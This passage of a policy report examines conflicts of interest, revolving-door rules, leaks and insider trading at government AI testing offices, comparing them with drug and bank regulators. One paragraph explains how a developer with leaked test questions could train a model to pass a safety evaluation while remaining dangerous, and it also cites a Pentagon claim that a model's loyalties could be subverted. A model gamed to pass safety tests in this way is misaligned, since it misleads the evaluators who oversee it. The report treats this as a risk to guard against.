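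The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest example. It began in contract negotiations, when the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "any lawful use" and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February 2026 President Trump announced that the government would cancel the contract. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 5 March, which barred its products from defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

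Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the designation reflected concern that someone could subvert the loyalties of Anthropic's models and sabotage an important operation. Evaluators could try to test this claim about how a model behaves. But confirming it would strengthen the Pentagon's position in a lawsuit, and finding no evidence for it would weaken that position. If a Pentagon evaluator confirmed the claim, few outsiders would trust the result, however carefully the evaluator had worked.

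The National Cyber Director's office nevertheless discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI for federal, state and local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The executive order signed a month later gave the main decisions to the NSA. The NSA now decides whether Anthropic's models count as dangerous enough for special treatment, although it uses one of them and is part of the Pentagon, which blacklisted the company.

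Those interests differ. The Pentagon is an opponent of Anthropic and might welcome a damaging result, but the NSA might prefer to keep using the model and say little about a useful hacking ability. The best protection is to have an agency with neither interest repeat the most important tests.

The British government has a financial stake in the industry. Its technology department, which founded UK AISI, set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies, partly by investing in them. The unit is unlikely to own much of OpenAI or Anthropic, but it could invest in a company that competes with them or builds products on their models. The government also wants the big developers to invest in Britain, as its memoranda with them on "AI opportunities" show.

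According to its research pages, UK AISI is part of the technology department, so the people who test models and those who invest in AI companies share an employer. The government could put some distance between the two groups by following its approach to Royal Bank of Scotland. After rescuing the bank in 2008, the government placed its shares in a separate company, UK Financial Investments, which managed them at arm's length from ministers. The Financial Services Authority continued to supervise the bank. A similar company could hold the government's AI investments, with no right to see test results before the public does.

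### Drug reviews, rejection letters and stress tests

American law gives drug regulators much less choice about publication. When the Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine with a new active ingredient, it must publish its main review documents within 30 days, with trade secrets removed. The documents must describe important disagreements with the company and among the reviewers. A similar rule for AI would stop a manager from hiding a dissenting evaluator's view or a developer from vetoing a conclusion.

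The agency long kept its rejection letters secret, so the public had to rely on what companies chose to announce. In a 2015 study in The BMJ, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases covered only 14% of the agency's statements about what was wrong, and in 11 cases the company issued no press release.

In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 old rejection letters, most of them for drugs it had later approved. That September it promised to publish new ones soon after sending them. The European Medicines Agency also publishes its assessment when it refuses a drug. The BMJ study is a good reason not to rely on developers to report the results of government tests, even if everything they publish is true.

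Bank supervisors publish some results and keep others secret. The Federal Reserve's annual stress tests estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The law requires the Fed to publish a summary of the results, which it does bank by bank. But the ratings that examiners give each bank stay secret.

Secrecy about bank supervision can hide serious problems. The Fed revealed only after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 that its supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. Publishing the findings earlier might have led the bank to fix the problems sooner, or depositors to withdraw their money sooner. Publishing an AI model's low safety score is much less dangerous than publishing a bank's rating, because AI models do not face runs.

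| Body | What it publishes about named companies | What it withholds | Can it choose to publish nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration | Reviews of approved new drugs, and rejection letters | Trade secrets | No, for approved drugs with a new active ingredient |
| Federal Reserve | Stress-test results | Ratings and examination reports | No, for stress tests |
| UK AISI | Results it selects | Some of its methods, and at least one developer's name | Yes |
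| CAISI | Reports on Chinese models, until it stopped | Results for named American models since June 2026 | Apparently |

The Fed's approach would suit AI testing. An office could run the same standard tests on every frontier model and publish the scores by name, good or bad, on the day the model is released. It would share the details of any flaws only with the developer and the agencies that need them. Neither a developer nor a White House official could then block an embarrassing score without also blocking everyone else's.

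## Leaving for a job at an AI company

An evaluator who wants to work for a developer faces restrictions during the job search, when they may still be testing that developer's models, and after they leave government. The United States rarely stops former staff from taking a job, but it limits their contact with the government on the new employer's behalf. Britain can ask them to wait before starting, though it has little power to enforce the wait.

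### The job search

For American employees, section 208 applies once they are negotiating with a company, but a related regulation applies earlier, as soon as they are "seeking employment". The FDA's *Seeking, Negotiating, and Post Employment Restrictions* explains these rules to the drug agency's staff, and they apply to CAISI too. An employee is seeking employment if:

- they are negotiating with the company;
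- the company has approached them about a job and they have given any answer except no; or
- they have approached the company, for example by sending an unsolicited CV. Asking only for an application form does not count.

An evaluator who asks OpenAI's recruiter to call back when the current test is over has not turned the recruiter down, so they have to stop working on the test. An evaluator does not have to stop because of a call from a headhunter who does not name the company. An evaluator who sends a company their CV and hears nothing for two months can go back to testing its models.

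FDA staff must also stay out of reviews of products that compete with the prospective employer's. Under the same rule at CAISI, an evaluator discussing a job with Anthropic might have to stop testing OpenAI's models too. They would also have to stop any work on industry-wide standards, unless they had only sent a CV and received no reply. An evaluator who applied to several developers at once might have no models left to test.

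Employees who step aside from work that affects a prospective employer should tell whoever assigns their work, but a written record is optional. Officials who file public financial disclosure reports must also submit a notice within three business days of starting job negotiations. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, an employee applying to the University of Maryland has nothing to report because none of their current work affects the university. Once an employee has stepped aside, the prospective employer can pay for their flights and hotel.

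These rules do not reach an evaluator who plans to apply to a developer next year and has contacted nobody.

Under the British government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, civil servants should approach their human resources team as early as possible, before making any commitment, and someone in their management chain normally countersigns their application for permission to take the job. A manager at UK AISI could then move an evaluator to other tests. But the rules do not define when a job search begins or when someone must step aside, and an evaluator could have several interviews with Google DeepMind before a manager sees the application. The institute would be wise to ask its staff to report interviews.

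### What section 207 forbids

After American employees leave, section 207 of Title 18, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, limits their contact with the government on behalf of others. It applies to part-time special government employees as well as regular staff, and has three main restrictions:

- A permanent bar covers any particular matter with specific parties, such as a test of one company's model, in which the employee took part personally and substantially. They can never contact a federal official on someone else's behalf to influence that matter.
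- A two-year bar covers similar matters that were pending under the employee's authority in their last year, even if they did no work on them. It mainly affects managers.
- A one-year bar stops former senior employees from contacting their old agency to seek official action on any subject. In 2026 it generally applies to people with basic pay of at least $197,220, not counting supplements for expensive areas. Most evaluators probably earn less than that.

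These restrictions generally don't stop someone from joining a company whose model they tested, or from working on that model there. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States* gives the example of an official who managed a research contract and then went to work for the contractor. She can write a paper telling her new colleagues whom to contact at her old agency and what to say, but she cannot make those contacts herself.

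The bars cover much more than formal lobbying. For example, a former official counts as trying to influence an agency if they discuss a licence with an old boss at a cocktail party, or sit silently beside a company's officers at a meeting. So does a former FDA medical officer who sends the agency a letter with trial data supporting a new employer's drug. Even if the letter contains only facts, its purpose is to win approval.

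CAISI does not approve models, so a former evaluator could probably answer its routine factual questions about their new employer's filters. But they could not argue that a finding from their own test was wrong. The permanent bar covers contact with every federal agency, so if the NSA relied on that test, they probably could not ask the NSA's director to leave the model off the list of covered models either.

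These limits could hinder safety work, since a developer's safety staff are often who evaluators most need to talk to. Section 207 has an exception for scientific or technological information, but the former employee must use the agency's procedures or obtain a certification. CAISI could make the exception easier to use by publishing procedures for former evaluators.

The two-year bar can also apply to managers who stepped aside from a matter. In one of the regulation's examples, an FDA division director steps aside from a drug review because his brother led the drug's development, but he keeps official responsibility for the review even though a deputy handles it. Similarly, a CAISI manager who had stayed out of OpenAI's tests because they used to work at OpenAI could still be subject to the bar if they returned to the company.

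Government staff are generally free to take a job at a company, but there is an exception for those involved in government purchasing. People who held certain posts on a contract worth more than $10 million, such as chief of the technical evaluation team, cannot accept pay from the contractor for a year. A CAISI evaluator who only tests models for safety would not fall under this rule, but one who led the technical assessment for a large purchase of AI services might.

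### The British Business Appointment Rules

British rules apply to the new job itself. The independent Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) used to advise on applications from the most senior people. The government closed it on 13 October 2025, according to *ACOBA's closure*, and the Civil Service Commission took over its work on civil servants. Gisela Stuart, the Commission's head, wrote in *Advising on exits* that departments still handle the vast majority of applications.

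| Grade | How long the rules apply | Who must apply | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most senior officials, from director general up | Two years | Everyone, for any new job | The prime minister, on the Commission's advice |
| Directors and deputy directors | Two years | Anyone who meets one of seven conditions | The department |
| Everyone else | One year, or exceptionally up to two | Anyone who meets one of seven conditions | The department |

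The seven conditions include official dealings with the new employer in the last two years and access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. An evaluator who had tested the new employer's model would normally meet the first condition, and one who had tested only a rival's model would normally meet the second.

The department can approve the job with or without conditions. DSIT usually tells leavers not to use privileged information, and often bans them from lobbying the government for six months to two years. It can also keep them out of certain parts of the new employer's business or make them wait up to two years after their last day before starting. The Cabinet Office's guidance for applicants, *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, adds that some jobs may be unsuitable because no condition or delay can remove the risk, for instance when an official has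 seen commercially sensitive information.

Under the British definition of lobbying, someone banned from lobbying can still give factual updates and respond to the government's requests. They cannot ask for a meeting, ask officials to make a decision or promote their company's position on their own initiative. A former evaluator could therefore answer UK AISI's questions about a model, but could not phone the institute to ask for a shorter test.

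Enforcement is weak because the rules set no fine or other penalty for someone who ignores them. The Commission publishes breaches in the cases it handles, but this embarrasses a well-known official more than a young engineer. A department could try to enforce a waiting period through an employment contract, but English courts strike down restrictions on future work that go further than necessary.

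The department must, however, tell the new employer about any conditions. This may be the most effective part of the rules, because a developer that wants to stay on good terms with the government has a reason to respect those conditions. Departments will also face more scrutiny. Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup* reports that the minister Pat McFadden asked the Commission to start regular audits of departments' decisions, and quotes him saying the old system was "too slow and puts people off government roles".

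### How the rules apply to UK AISI's technical staff

Most of UK AISI's evaluators probably come under the one-year version. Their total pay can be similar to a senior official's, but much of it is a special allowance for technical talent. At the top level in AISI's *Cyber Security Researcher* advert, the package was £125,000 to £135,000, but the base salary was £68,770, which suggests a grade below the Senior Civil Service. AISI could ask its department to extend the period to two years for its most sensitive posts, but it has not said that it does.

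The rules also apply to people on fixed-term contracts. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* describes how DSIT has sought to hire specialists without an open competition, under exceptions meant to provide rare skills for a fixed period. Someone whose contract ends in a year has to think about their next employer much sooner than a permanent civil servant does.

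The rules mention civil servants on loan to other organisations, but not people on loan to the civil service. A developer's employee who spent a year at UK AISI and then went back might not need to apply. The secondment agreement should therefore set its own waiting period, or at least bar the person from work where they could use rivals' secrets.

Under the guidance, officials should not normally work in a sector for which they held regulatory or commercial responsibility. Evaluators can argue that this does not apply to them, because UK AISI does not regulate anyone. The guidance also treats a return to a former profession as a reason for leniency, because the person already had experience in the sector. That leniency would help a former Google DeepMind researcher who wanted to go back, but it is a poor fit for AI testing, because the researcher may have spent the past year learning how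 Anthropic and OpenAI protect their models.

### Documented moves

The best-known move from a testing office to a developer is Elizabeth Kelly's. She became the first director of the US institute in early 2024 and led it when it reached its agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. She left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to *Elizabeth Kelly*, a profile by Concordia, a non-profit that organises conferences.

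There is no public evidence that Kelly favoured Anthropic while in office or broke any rule by joining it. Section 207 did not forbid the move. But if she took part personally and substantially in the Anthropic agreement, as a director probably would, she can never represent the company to the government on it. Under the regulation, amendments normally count as part of the original agreement, so Anthropic would then have needed someone else to negotiate the updated 2026 terms.

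DSIT lists two senior officials who joined Anthropic in 2025, neither of them as a UK AISI evaluator:

- Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, left on 28 February and joined Anthropic's policy division on 18 March. The department told her not to engage with the government for three months, and not to lobby for policies or contracts that would particularly benefit Anthropic for a year.
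- James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, left on 1 December and started at Anthropic the next day. He had no waiting period or lobbying ban, only the usual conditions about commercial discussions and privileged information.

Lowe's light conditions may be reasonable for a technical job that involves no lobbying. But they look odd compared with the one-year lobbying ban that DSIT (2026) gave its communications director when the director joined the national cricket board.

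McGregor's conditions expressly allowed her to work on Anthropic's memorandum with the British government. Under section 207, an American official who had helped negotiate such an agreement could never represent the company on it. They could contact the government about most other subjects straight away, unless they were senior enough for the one-year ban. Britain's approach made it easier for the company and the government to work together, but section 207 is better at stopping someone from negotiating both sides of the same deal.

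These records do not show how many British evaluators have joined developers, because DSIT publishes decisions only for senior officials, not for ordinary researchers. UK AISI could publish an annual count of these moves by employer without naming anyone.

### Bank examiners, ECB supervisors and drug reviewers

In 2004, Congress banned some bank examiners from taking certain jobs. The banking agencies jointly implemented the law in the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005). The Federal Reserve's version, *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers people who had lead responsibility for a bank during at least two of their last twelve months at the Fed. For a year after leaving, they cannot accept pay from that bank or its parent company, even as a consultant.

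An examiner who breaks this rule can face a penalty of up to $250,000 and a ban of up to five years from the banking industry. The Fed's chair can waive the restriction if doing so would not affect the integrity of bank supervision. In 2016 the Fed extended its restrictions to more senior examiners, including some deputies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Extends Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2016). But the rule does not stop an examiner from joining a rival bank the day after leaving the Fed.

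The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, covers rivals too. Under the ECB's *Staff Rules* (2026), supervisors must wait before joining a bank that they directly supervised or one of its direct competitors:

| Grade | The supervised bank | A direct competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff | One year, or exceptionally up to two | Six months |
| Middle grades | Six months | Three months |

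These periods apply to people who worked in supervision for at least six months. They run from the day the person stops supervising the bank, so someone who spends their last four months at the ECB on other work has already served part of the wait. For anyone who worked at the ECB for four years or less, the wait cannot exceed half their time there, so a supervisor who left after ten months would wait at most five.

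The shorter wait for competitors makes sense for banks, where the main worry is that a supervisor might go easy on a future employer. AI testing offices also have to worry that an evaluator will take one developer's secrets to another, so if anything, they should require a longer wait for competitors.

American drug reviewers can join a company whose drug they have just reviewed. Section 207 limits their contact with the government as it does for CAISI's staff. The FDA also has its own one-year rule, *Temporary disqualification of former employees* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which stops former staff from appearing as an agent or attorney in matters that were under their responsibility. It adds little to the longer bars in section 207. In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules apply to drug reviewers too.

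Staff at the EU AI Office must tell the Commission about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's interests, the Commission can forbid it or set conditions.

### An evaluator who joins the company they tested

The table shows what an evaluator could do under each set of rules if they tested company A's model until their last day in government and then joined A's safety team. The evaluator has no managerial duties and is below the senior grades. For the two bank supervisors, a bank takes the place of company A, and the table assumes that both are senior enough for the one-year ban to apply.

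| Former job | Day 1 | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI evaluator | Can join, but cannot represent A to the government on the test | The same | The same, for as long as the matter lasts |
| UK AISI evaluator | Needs the department's approval, which may require a wait or ban lobbying | Normally free of the rules | Free of the rules |
| EU AI Office evaluator | Must notify the Commission, which can forbid the job or set conditions | The same | Free of these limits |
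| FDA drug reviewer | Can join, but cannot represent A to the government on the review | The same | The same, for as long as the matter lasts |
| Senior Federal Reserve examiner | Cannot accept pay from the bank | Can join | Can join |
| Senior ECB supervisor | Cannot join | Can normally join | Can join |

If the CAISI evaluator had run the centre, they could not contact it on A's behalf about any subject in the first year after leaving. In the second year, they still could not raise tests that had been pending under them in their last year in the job, but they could raise other subjects. After that, only the permanent bar would remain, which covers matters they personally took part in.

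Secrecy duties can last longer than any of these periods. They are especially important here because the evaluator knows which questions CAISI uses to look for dangerous abilities, and their new job may be to improve A's scores. Section 207 would allow them to help train the model if they did not contact the government about it. Some of CAISI's questions may be classified. For the rest, CAISI needs a nondisclosure agreement that continues after employment, and it should replace the questions a departing evaluator has seen.

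### Whether the next version is the same matter

The permanent bar applies only to the "same particular matter". If company A releases a new version six months later, the bar stops the former evaluator from talking to CAISI about it only if the new version counts as the same matter. Under the regulation, officials should consider whether the basic facts, parties, issues and confidential information are the same or related, and how much time has passed.

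Its examples come from other industries but are helpful. If the Army orders another million mortar shells to the same design, the new order is part of the original matter. The order may be a new matter if the shells have new design features and the company has to develop a new way of delivering them. By the same reasoning, a model with a repaired filter is probably the same matter as the original, and a model trained from scratch a year later is probably a new one.

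Advice to a developer can connect two models that would otherwise be treated as separate. If a company asks a regulator for guidance before applying for approval of a product, and the agency tells it which further studies to run, an official who helped write that advice cannot later represent the company in its application. Likewise, an evaluator who told a developer how to fix its next model's safeguards may have taken part in that model's test before it began.

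The access agreement creates a further problem if it covers every test, because the regulation almost always treats a contract as a single matter. An agency can, however, divide a large contract into separate tasks. In a Navy example, an engineer who supervised an oil clean-up in Maine can later negotiate for the contractor over lead paint in Connecticut, under the same contract, because the work, place and time are different. Dividing the agreement this way would help an evaluator who had tested only one model, but someone who had negotiated the whole agreement still could not represent A on any test under it.

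CAISI could avoid many disputes by deciding this when an evaluator leaves. A short letter could list the models the evaluator can never discuss with the government on A's behalf and explain how CAISI will treat updates to those models.

In Britain, the conditions on a former official's new job usually name the employer and a period of time, so it rarely matters which model an evaluator tested. An evaluator who joins an AI company under a one-year lobbying ban cannot lobby for it about any of its models during that year. Afterwards, they can lobby even about the model they tested, as long as they don't disclose confidential information about it.

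### Who should pay for a waiting period

An unpaid waiting period may push evaluators to leave earlier or stop them from joining. In Britain, the department should first look for other work the person can do during the wait. If there is none, it can consider paying them, after consulting the Cabinet Office. The person has no automatic right to payment, which depends partly on whether they could reasonably have expected to wait.

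The ECB offers more certainty. Under *Zmiany zasad etyki zawodowej EBC* (2016), the Polish text of a change to the ECB's employment terms, former staff receive benefits if a waiting period leaves them unemployed and they cannot find other suitable work. According to the ECB's pension rules, these benefits include a special monthly allowance.

The Fed's regulation provides no pay for senior examiners during their year away from the bank. They can work for another bank that year, which makes the ban less of a hardship. AI evaluators would have fewer options if a ban covered every frontier developer.

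The developer would probably be willing to pay the evaluator's salary for a few months, since that is a small sum to a company that wants a particular researcher. But the evaluator would then depend on the company for income during the months meant to separate them. A developer could also promise a large signing bonus for later, which would be hard for a government to detect.

The government should therefore pay evaluators during the wait, at least those who have seen unreleased models. UK AISI could afford this. Six months of the top package in its cyber job advert costs £62,500 to £67,500, so paying 20 people a year to wait that long would take about 2% of the institute's budget. CAISI has far less money and would struggle to do the same. It could instead have departing evaluators spend their last few months testing models already on sale, and count that time towards the wait, as the ECB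 does.

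## Responding to leaks, insider trading and whistleblowing

No government AI evaluator is publicly known to have leaked a developer's secrets or traded on a test result. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because an FDA chemist traded on the agency's secrets for nearly five years before investigators caught him, and UK AISI has existed for only three years. His case and two others, from bank supervision and auditing, best show how a leak from a testing office might be discovered.

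### The chemist who traded on drug approvals

Cheng Yi Liang had worked at the FDA since 1996 and had access to its system for tracking new drug applications. From July 2006 he used it to learn how the agency was likely to decide. He bought a company's shares before good news was announced, and sold or bet on a fall before bad news. According to the stock market regulator, the SEC (2011), he traded ahead of at least 27 announcements involving 19 companies.

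In January 2011 Liang bought 46,875 shares in Clinical Data, which was waiting for a decision on its antidepressant Viibryd. The FDA announced the drug's approval after the market closed on a Friday. The share price jumped from about $15 to almost $25 by Monday morning, and he sold all his shares within 15 minutes, making about $384,000. Investigators had already installed software on his work computer on 6 January to capture images of his screen, and the images showed him reading about Viibryd, according to the Justice Department's *FDA Chemist Pleads Guilty to Using Insider Information to Trade*.

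Financial disclosure did not stop the FDA chemist, who traded through seven accounts in other people's names, including his 84-year-old mother's, and left them off his annual forms. His 2010 form, for example, omitted about $1,040,000 in trading income from the year before, according to the Justice Department's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to Prison in FDA Insider Trading Case* (2012). The SEC investigated him and referred the case to prosecutors. A testing office would probably need similar outside help, because it can see which files an evaluator opened but not what their relatives bought.

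Liang pleaded guilty to securities fraud and making false statements. A judge ordered him to forfeit the $3.7 million he had gained or avoided losing, and in March 2012 sentenced him to five years in prison. No later ruling appears to have overturned his conviction.

### New York Fed documents at Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal, a former bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs in July 2014. While there, he obtained about 35 confidential documents on about 20 occasions from Jason Gross, a friend who still worked at the New York Fed, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*.

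Goldman had assigned Bansal to work on a bank he used to examine, although he had signed a form barring him from accepting pay from that bank for a year. Goldman's outside lawyers thought the form ruled out only direct dealings with the client, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021). New York State's financial regulator concluded he had broken the restriction, Courthouse News reported.

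Bansal's case involved no share trading. Goldman advised banks on mergers, which need regulators' approval, so knowing what regulators thought of a client was useful. Bansal said he wanted to impress his bosses, according to the Daily Herald. One evening in September, after dinner with former colleagues, he told a managing director, Joseph Jiampietro, by phone the confidential rating that regulators were about to give a client bank's management. Within a minute of that call ending, Jiampietro was on the phone to the client's finance chief, and they talked for an hour. Jiampietro denied passing on the rating, but the administrative judge did not find his denial credible.

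Three days later, Bansal circulated another confidential document during an internal conference call. Goldman's legal and compliance staff investigated, and a partner reported the scheme to the authorities. The company fired both men a week after the call.

Goldman paid far more than the individuals did, with $50 million going to the state regulator and $36.3 million to the Fed (Federal Reserve Board, 2016). It also agreed that for three years it would turn down new consulting work that required the state's confidential information. Bansal pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received two years' probation and a $5,000 fine. Regulators also barred him from the banking and securities industries. Gross received probation and community service, according to *Ex-Fed Staffer Dodges Jail After Leaking Docs To Goldman* (Kass, 2016).

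Jiampietro fought the Fed for more than five years. The case had to start again after the Supreme Court ruled that another agency had improperly appointed its in-house judges. He then argued that the Fed's secrecy rule bound only people who had received information from the Fed itself. The new judge rejected this argument in December 2021 because the rule covers "any person in possession" of the information. She found that he had committed misconduct but left his culpability to be decided at a hearing. The hearing never took place because he accepted a permanent ban from banking in April 2022 (Federal Reserve Board, 2022).

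CAISI has no comparable power. If a developer hired an evaluator and used them to obtain another company's test results, CAISI could end its agreement with the developer, but it could not fine the developer or ban the evaluator from working in AI.

### KPMG and the secret inspection lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a sample of the audits done by American accounting firms. Firms are not supposed to know in advance which audits it will choose.

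KPMG, one of the largest firms, had done badly in these inspections for several years and recruited staff from the board. Prosecutors said that one of them, Cynthia Holder, passed on inspection plans before she left the board in 2015 and later got more from a former colleague. KPMG partners used the plans to review and revise the paperwork for the selected audits before inspectors saw it, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018). They kept the real reason for the reviews within a "circle of trust" and gave other partners a false one.

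KPMG got better inspection results, and Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader at the board, may have hoped to get a job. The Accountant reported that after the board passed him over for promotion in January 2017, he sent Holder his CV and that year's list, which he called a "grocery list". The scheme came out when a KPMG partner learned that one of her audits was on the list and told her supervisor.

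KPMG paid a $50 million civil penalty. In 2019, a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, KPMG's national head of audit quality. Middendorf was sentenced to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, according to *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec* by Latham & Watkins, which represented Wada in his appeal.

At both Goldman and KPMG, the company's own staff exposed the leak after someone shared the information too widely. If an AI developer used leaked test results more discreetly, neither its own staff nor the testing office might ever catch it.

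### Leaked test questions

A secret inspection list and a secret set of test questions both let an outsider judge a large body of work from a small sample. This works only if the company cannot prepare the sample specially. Suppose a model refuses 70% of all dangerous requests. If its developer obtains the 200 requests used in a government test and trains the model to refuse them, the model could score 100% and still be just as dangerous in ordinary use.

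Leaked test questions may do more lasting damage than a leaked inspection list. The board's 2017 list was useful only for that year's inspections, but a leaked question can spoil every later test that includes it. Cheating with leaked questions also takes fewer people, because one engineer could add them to a model's training data, while KPMG needed partners to go back through individual audits.

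Proving that a developer cheated would be harder, because it could have trained its model on the test questions by accident. The evidence would probably have to come from messages, training records or an employee like the KPMG partner. A testing office can protect its next test without such proof by replacing the questions as soon as it suspects a leak.

The SEC also found that many KPMG auditors had cheated on internal training exams by sharing answers (*KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019).

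### United States v. Blaszczak

David Blaszczak was a consultant who had once worked for the agency that runs Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. A contact there told him about planned cuts to Medicare payments for certain treatments. He told people at a hedge fund, who bet against the companies that would lose money.

Prosecutors won convictions in 2018 under laws on wire fraud, securities fraud and theft of government property. To prove fraud, they had to show that the defendants set out to obtain "property", and to prove theft, that the agency's information was a "thing of value".

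The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, at first upheld the convictions. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Kelly v. United States* (2020). In that case, officials had closed traffic lanes on a bridge to punish a mayor, and the Court held that they had misused the state's power to regulate traffic but had not tried to take its property.

In December 2022 a divided Second Circuit panel applied the same reasoning to Medicare's plans. It held that an agency's confidential information about a regulation it has not yet issued is neither property nor a thing of value under these laws, as Morrison Foerster's *Second Circuit Nixes Theory of Insider Trading on Confidential Government Agency Information* explains. By then the Justice Department had agreed that the main convictions could not be upheld.

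The decision led prosecutors in the KPMG case to concede that their evidence did not show that the inspection plans were property, and in December 2023 the Second Circuit sent the case back so that they could drop it, according to King & Spalding. A judge vacated Middendorf's and Wada's convictions two months later.

Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reported that the judge also threw out the convictions of Holder and three others who had pleaded guilty. These included Holder's conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC, although *Blaszczak* did not affect that charge. The government had already deported one defendant because of his guilty plea. KPMG's settlement with the SEC was a separate civil matter.

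The Goldman convictions have a similar weakness. Gross pleaded guilty to stealing government property, but a defendant in his position could now argue that a bank's rating is regulatory information of the kind discussed in *Blaszczak*. The Fed's rules describe such information as the Fed's property, which might help prosecutors, but the argument is untested.

### What Blaszczak leaves open for AI tests

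*Blaszczak* does not cover all government information. Dechert (2023) summarises the ruling as applying to "confidential, pre-decisional information", and much of what an AI evaluator knows does not fit that description. The table gives a likely answer for each type of information, though no court has ruled on any of them.

| What the evaluator leaks | Would it count as property? | Why |
|---|---|---|
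| Which models the office will test, and when | Probably not | It closely resembles KPMG's inspection lists |
| The developer's training methods | Yes, the developer's | The Supreme Court treated a company's confidential business information as property in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) |
| The office's test results | Unclear | They may inform a decision to restrict the model, but they are also research findings |
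| Secret test questions | Unclear, but the case is stronger than for results | They cost money to write, and companies sell similar ones |

CAISI's results are the hardest to classify. A defendant could argue that they are regulatory because the Commerce Department uses them to decide on export controls. Prosecutors could reply that CAISI only measures what models can do.

The ruling also binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Judges in Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters, could disagree. Prosecutors could still use laws that do not depend on government property, including the Trade Secrets Act and ordinary insider-trading law.

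### Insider trading on test results

An AI evaluator has more opportunity to trade on secrets now that Anthropic and xAI's parent company are listed. If an evaluator learned that a model was dangerous enough for the government to restrict, they could sell the developer's shares before investors found out that the company might lose weeks of sales. An unexpectedly good result could raise the share price.

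Test results can affect other companies too. A cloud provider that sells access to the model could lose revenue if the model is restricted. If the model can defeat a popular security product, the product's maker may lose customers.

Ordinary American insider-trading law, which comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, forbids trading on material non-public information in breach of a duty of trust. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Many test scores would not be material, especially if they only confirmed what everyone expected.

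The SEC applied this law to Liang. A month after his sentencing, Congress used the STOCK Act to remove any doubt that the law covers federal staff. The Act states that executive-branch employees owe a duty of trust to the government and the public over information they learn through their jobs. The maximum prison sentence for insider trading is 20 years. An evaluator who tips off a friend can be liable without trading, because giving a friend the information can count as a personal benefit.

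An evaluator who sold Anthropic shares because a test went badly could be committing a crime, even if the holding was small enough to be exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules.

It would also be risky for evaluators to trade in a company other than the one whose model they tested. In 2024 a California jury found Matthew Panuwat, a drug company executive, liable for insider trading because he had bought options in a similar company after learning that his employer was about to be sold. He appealed the verdict. An evaluator who bought Alphabet shares after seeing a poor result for Anthropic could face the same accusation.

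In Britain, the Criminal Justice Act 1993 makes it an offence to deal in shares on the basis of inside information, to encourage someone else to do so, or to disclose the information outside the proper performance of one's job. The information must be specific and likely to have a significant effect on the price. The maximum sentence is ten years. The Act applies only to certain markets, but a British evaluator who traded on Nasdaq would also be subject to American law, which covers trades on American exchanges regardless of the trader's nationality.

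### Bets on prediction markets

Some prediction markets have offered bets on which company will have the top-ranked AI model at the end of the month. An evaluator might know the answer and could profit from it without owning shares in any developer, so a rule that covered only shares would not cover such bets.

Since 2010, the Commodity Exchange Act has barred federal employees from using non-public information from their jobs to trade futures, options or swaps for personal gain. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act covers bets on exchanges overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Whether a given bet counts as a swap can be disputed, and offshore sites are harder to police.

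Enforcement against insider trading on prediction markets has begun. Kalshi, one of the largest exchanges, reported suspicious bets on the president's speeches that apparently earned a federally employed teleprompter operator about $90,000, according to Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches*. Kalshi said it was working with the commission on the case. In May the House Oversight Committee began investigating how Kalshi and its rival Polymarket verify users and detect insider trading, according to its *Comer Launches Investigation Into Insider Trading on Prediction Market Platforms* (2026).

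In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned service members and civilian staff not to trade on non-public information, classified or not (Tupikova, 2026, *Hegseth Bans Pentagon Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*). The warning should also cover evaluators at the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published a similar warning for CAISI.

The Senate went further in April and banned its own members and staff from these markets altogether. That ban does not cover the executive branch, as POGO's *Legislation Can Stop Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* points out. A pending House bill would also ban executive-branch employees from trading, according to Roll Call's *Prediction markets put under spotlight by House oversight panel* (2026). A testing office could ban its evaluators from any bet about AI without waiting for that bill. This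 would restrict them very little, and investigators would not have to prove what someone knew when they placed a bet.

In Britain, betting with inside information can count as cheating under the Gambling Act 2005, an offence that carries up to two years in prison. In April 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people over bets on the date of the 2024 general election.

### Lawful whistleblowing

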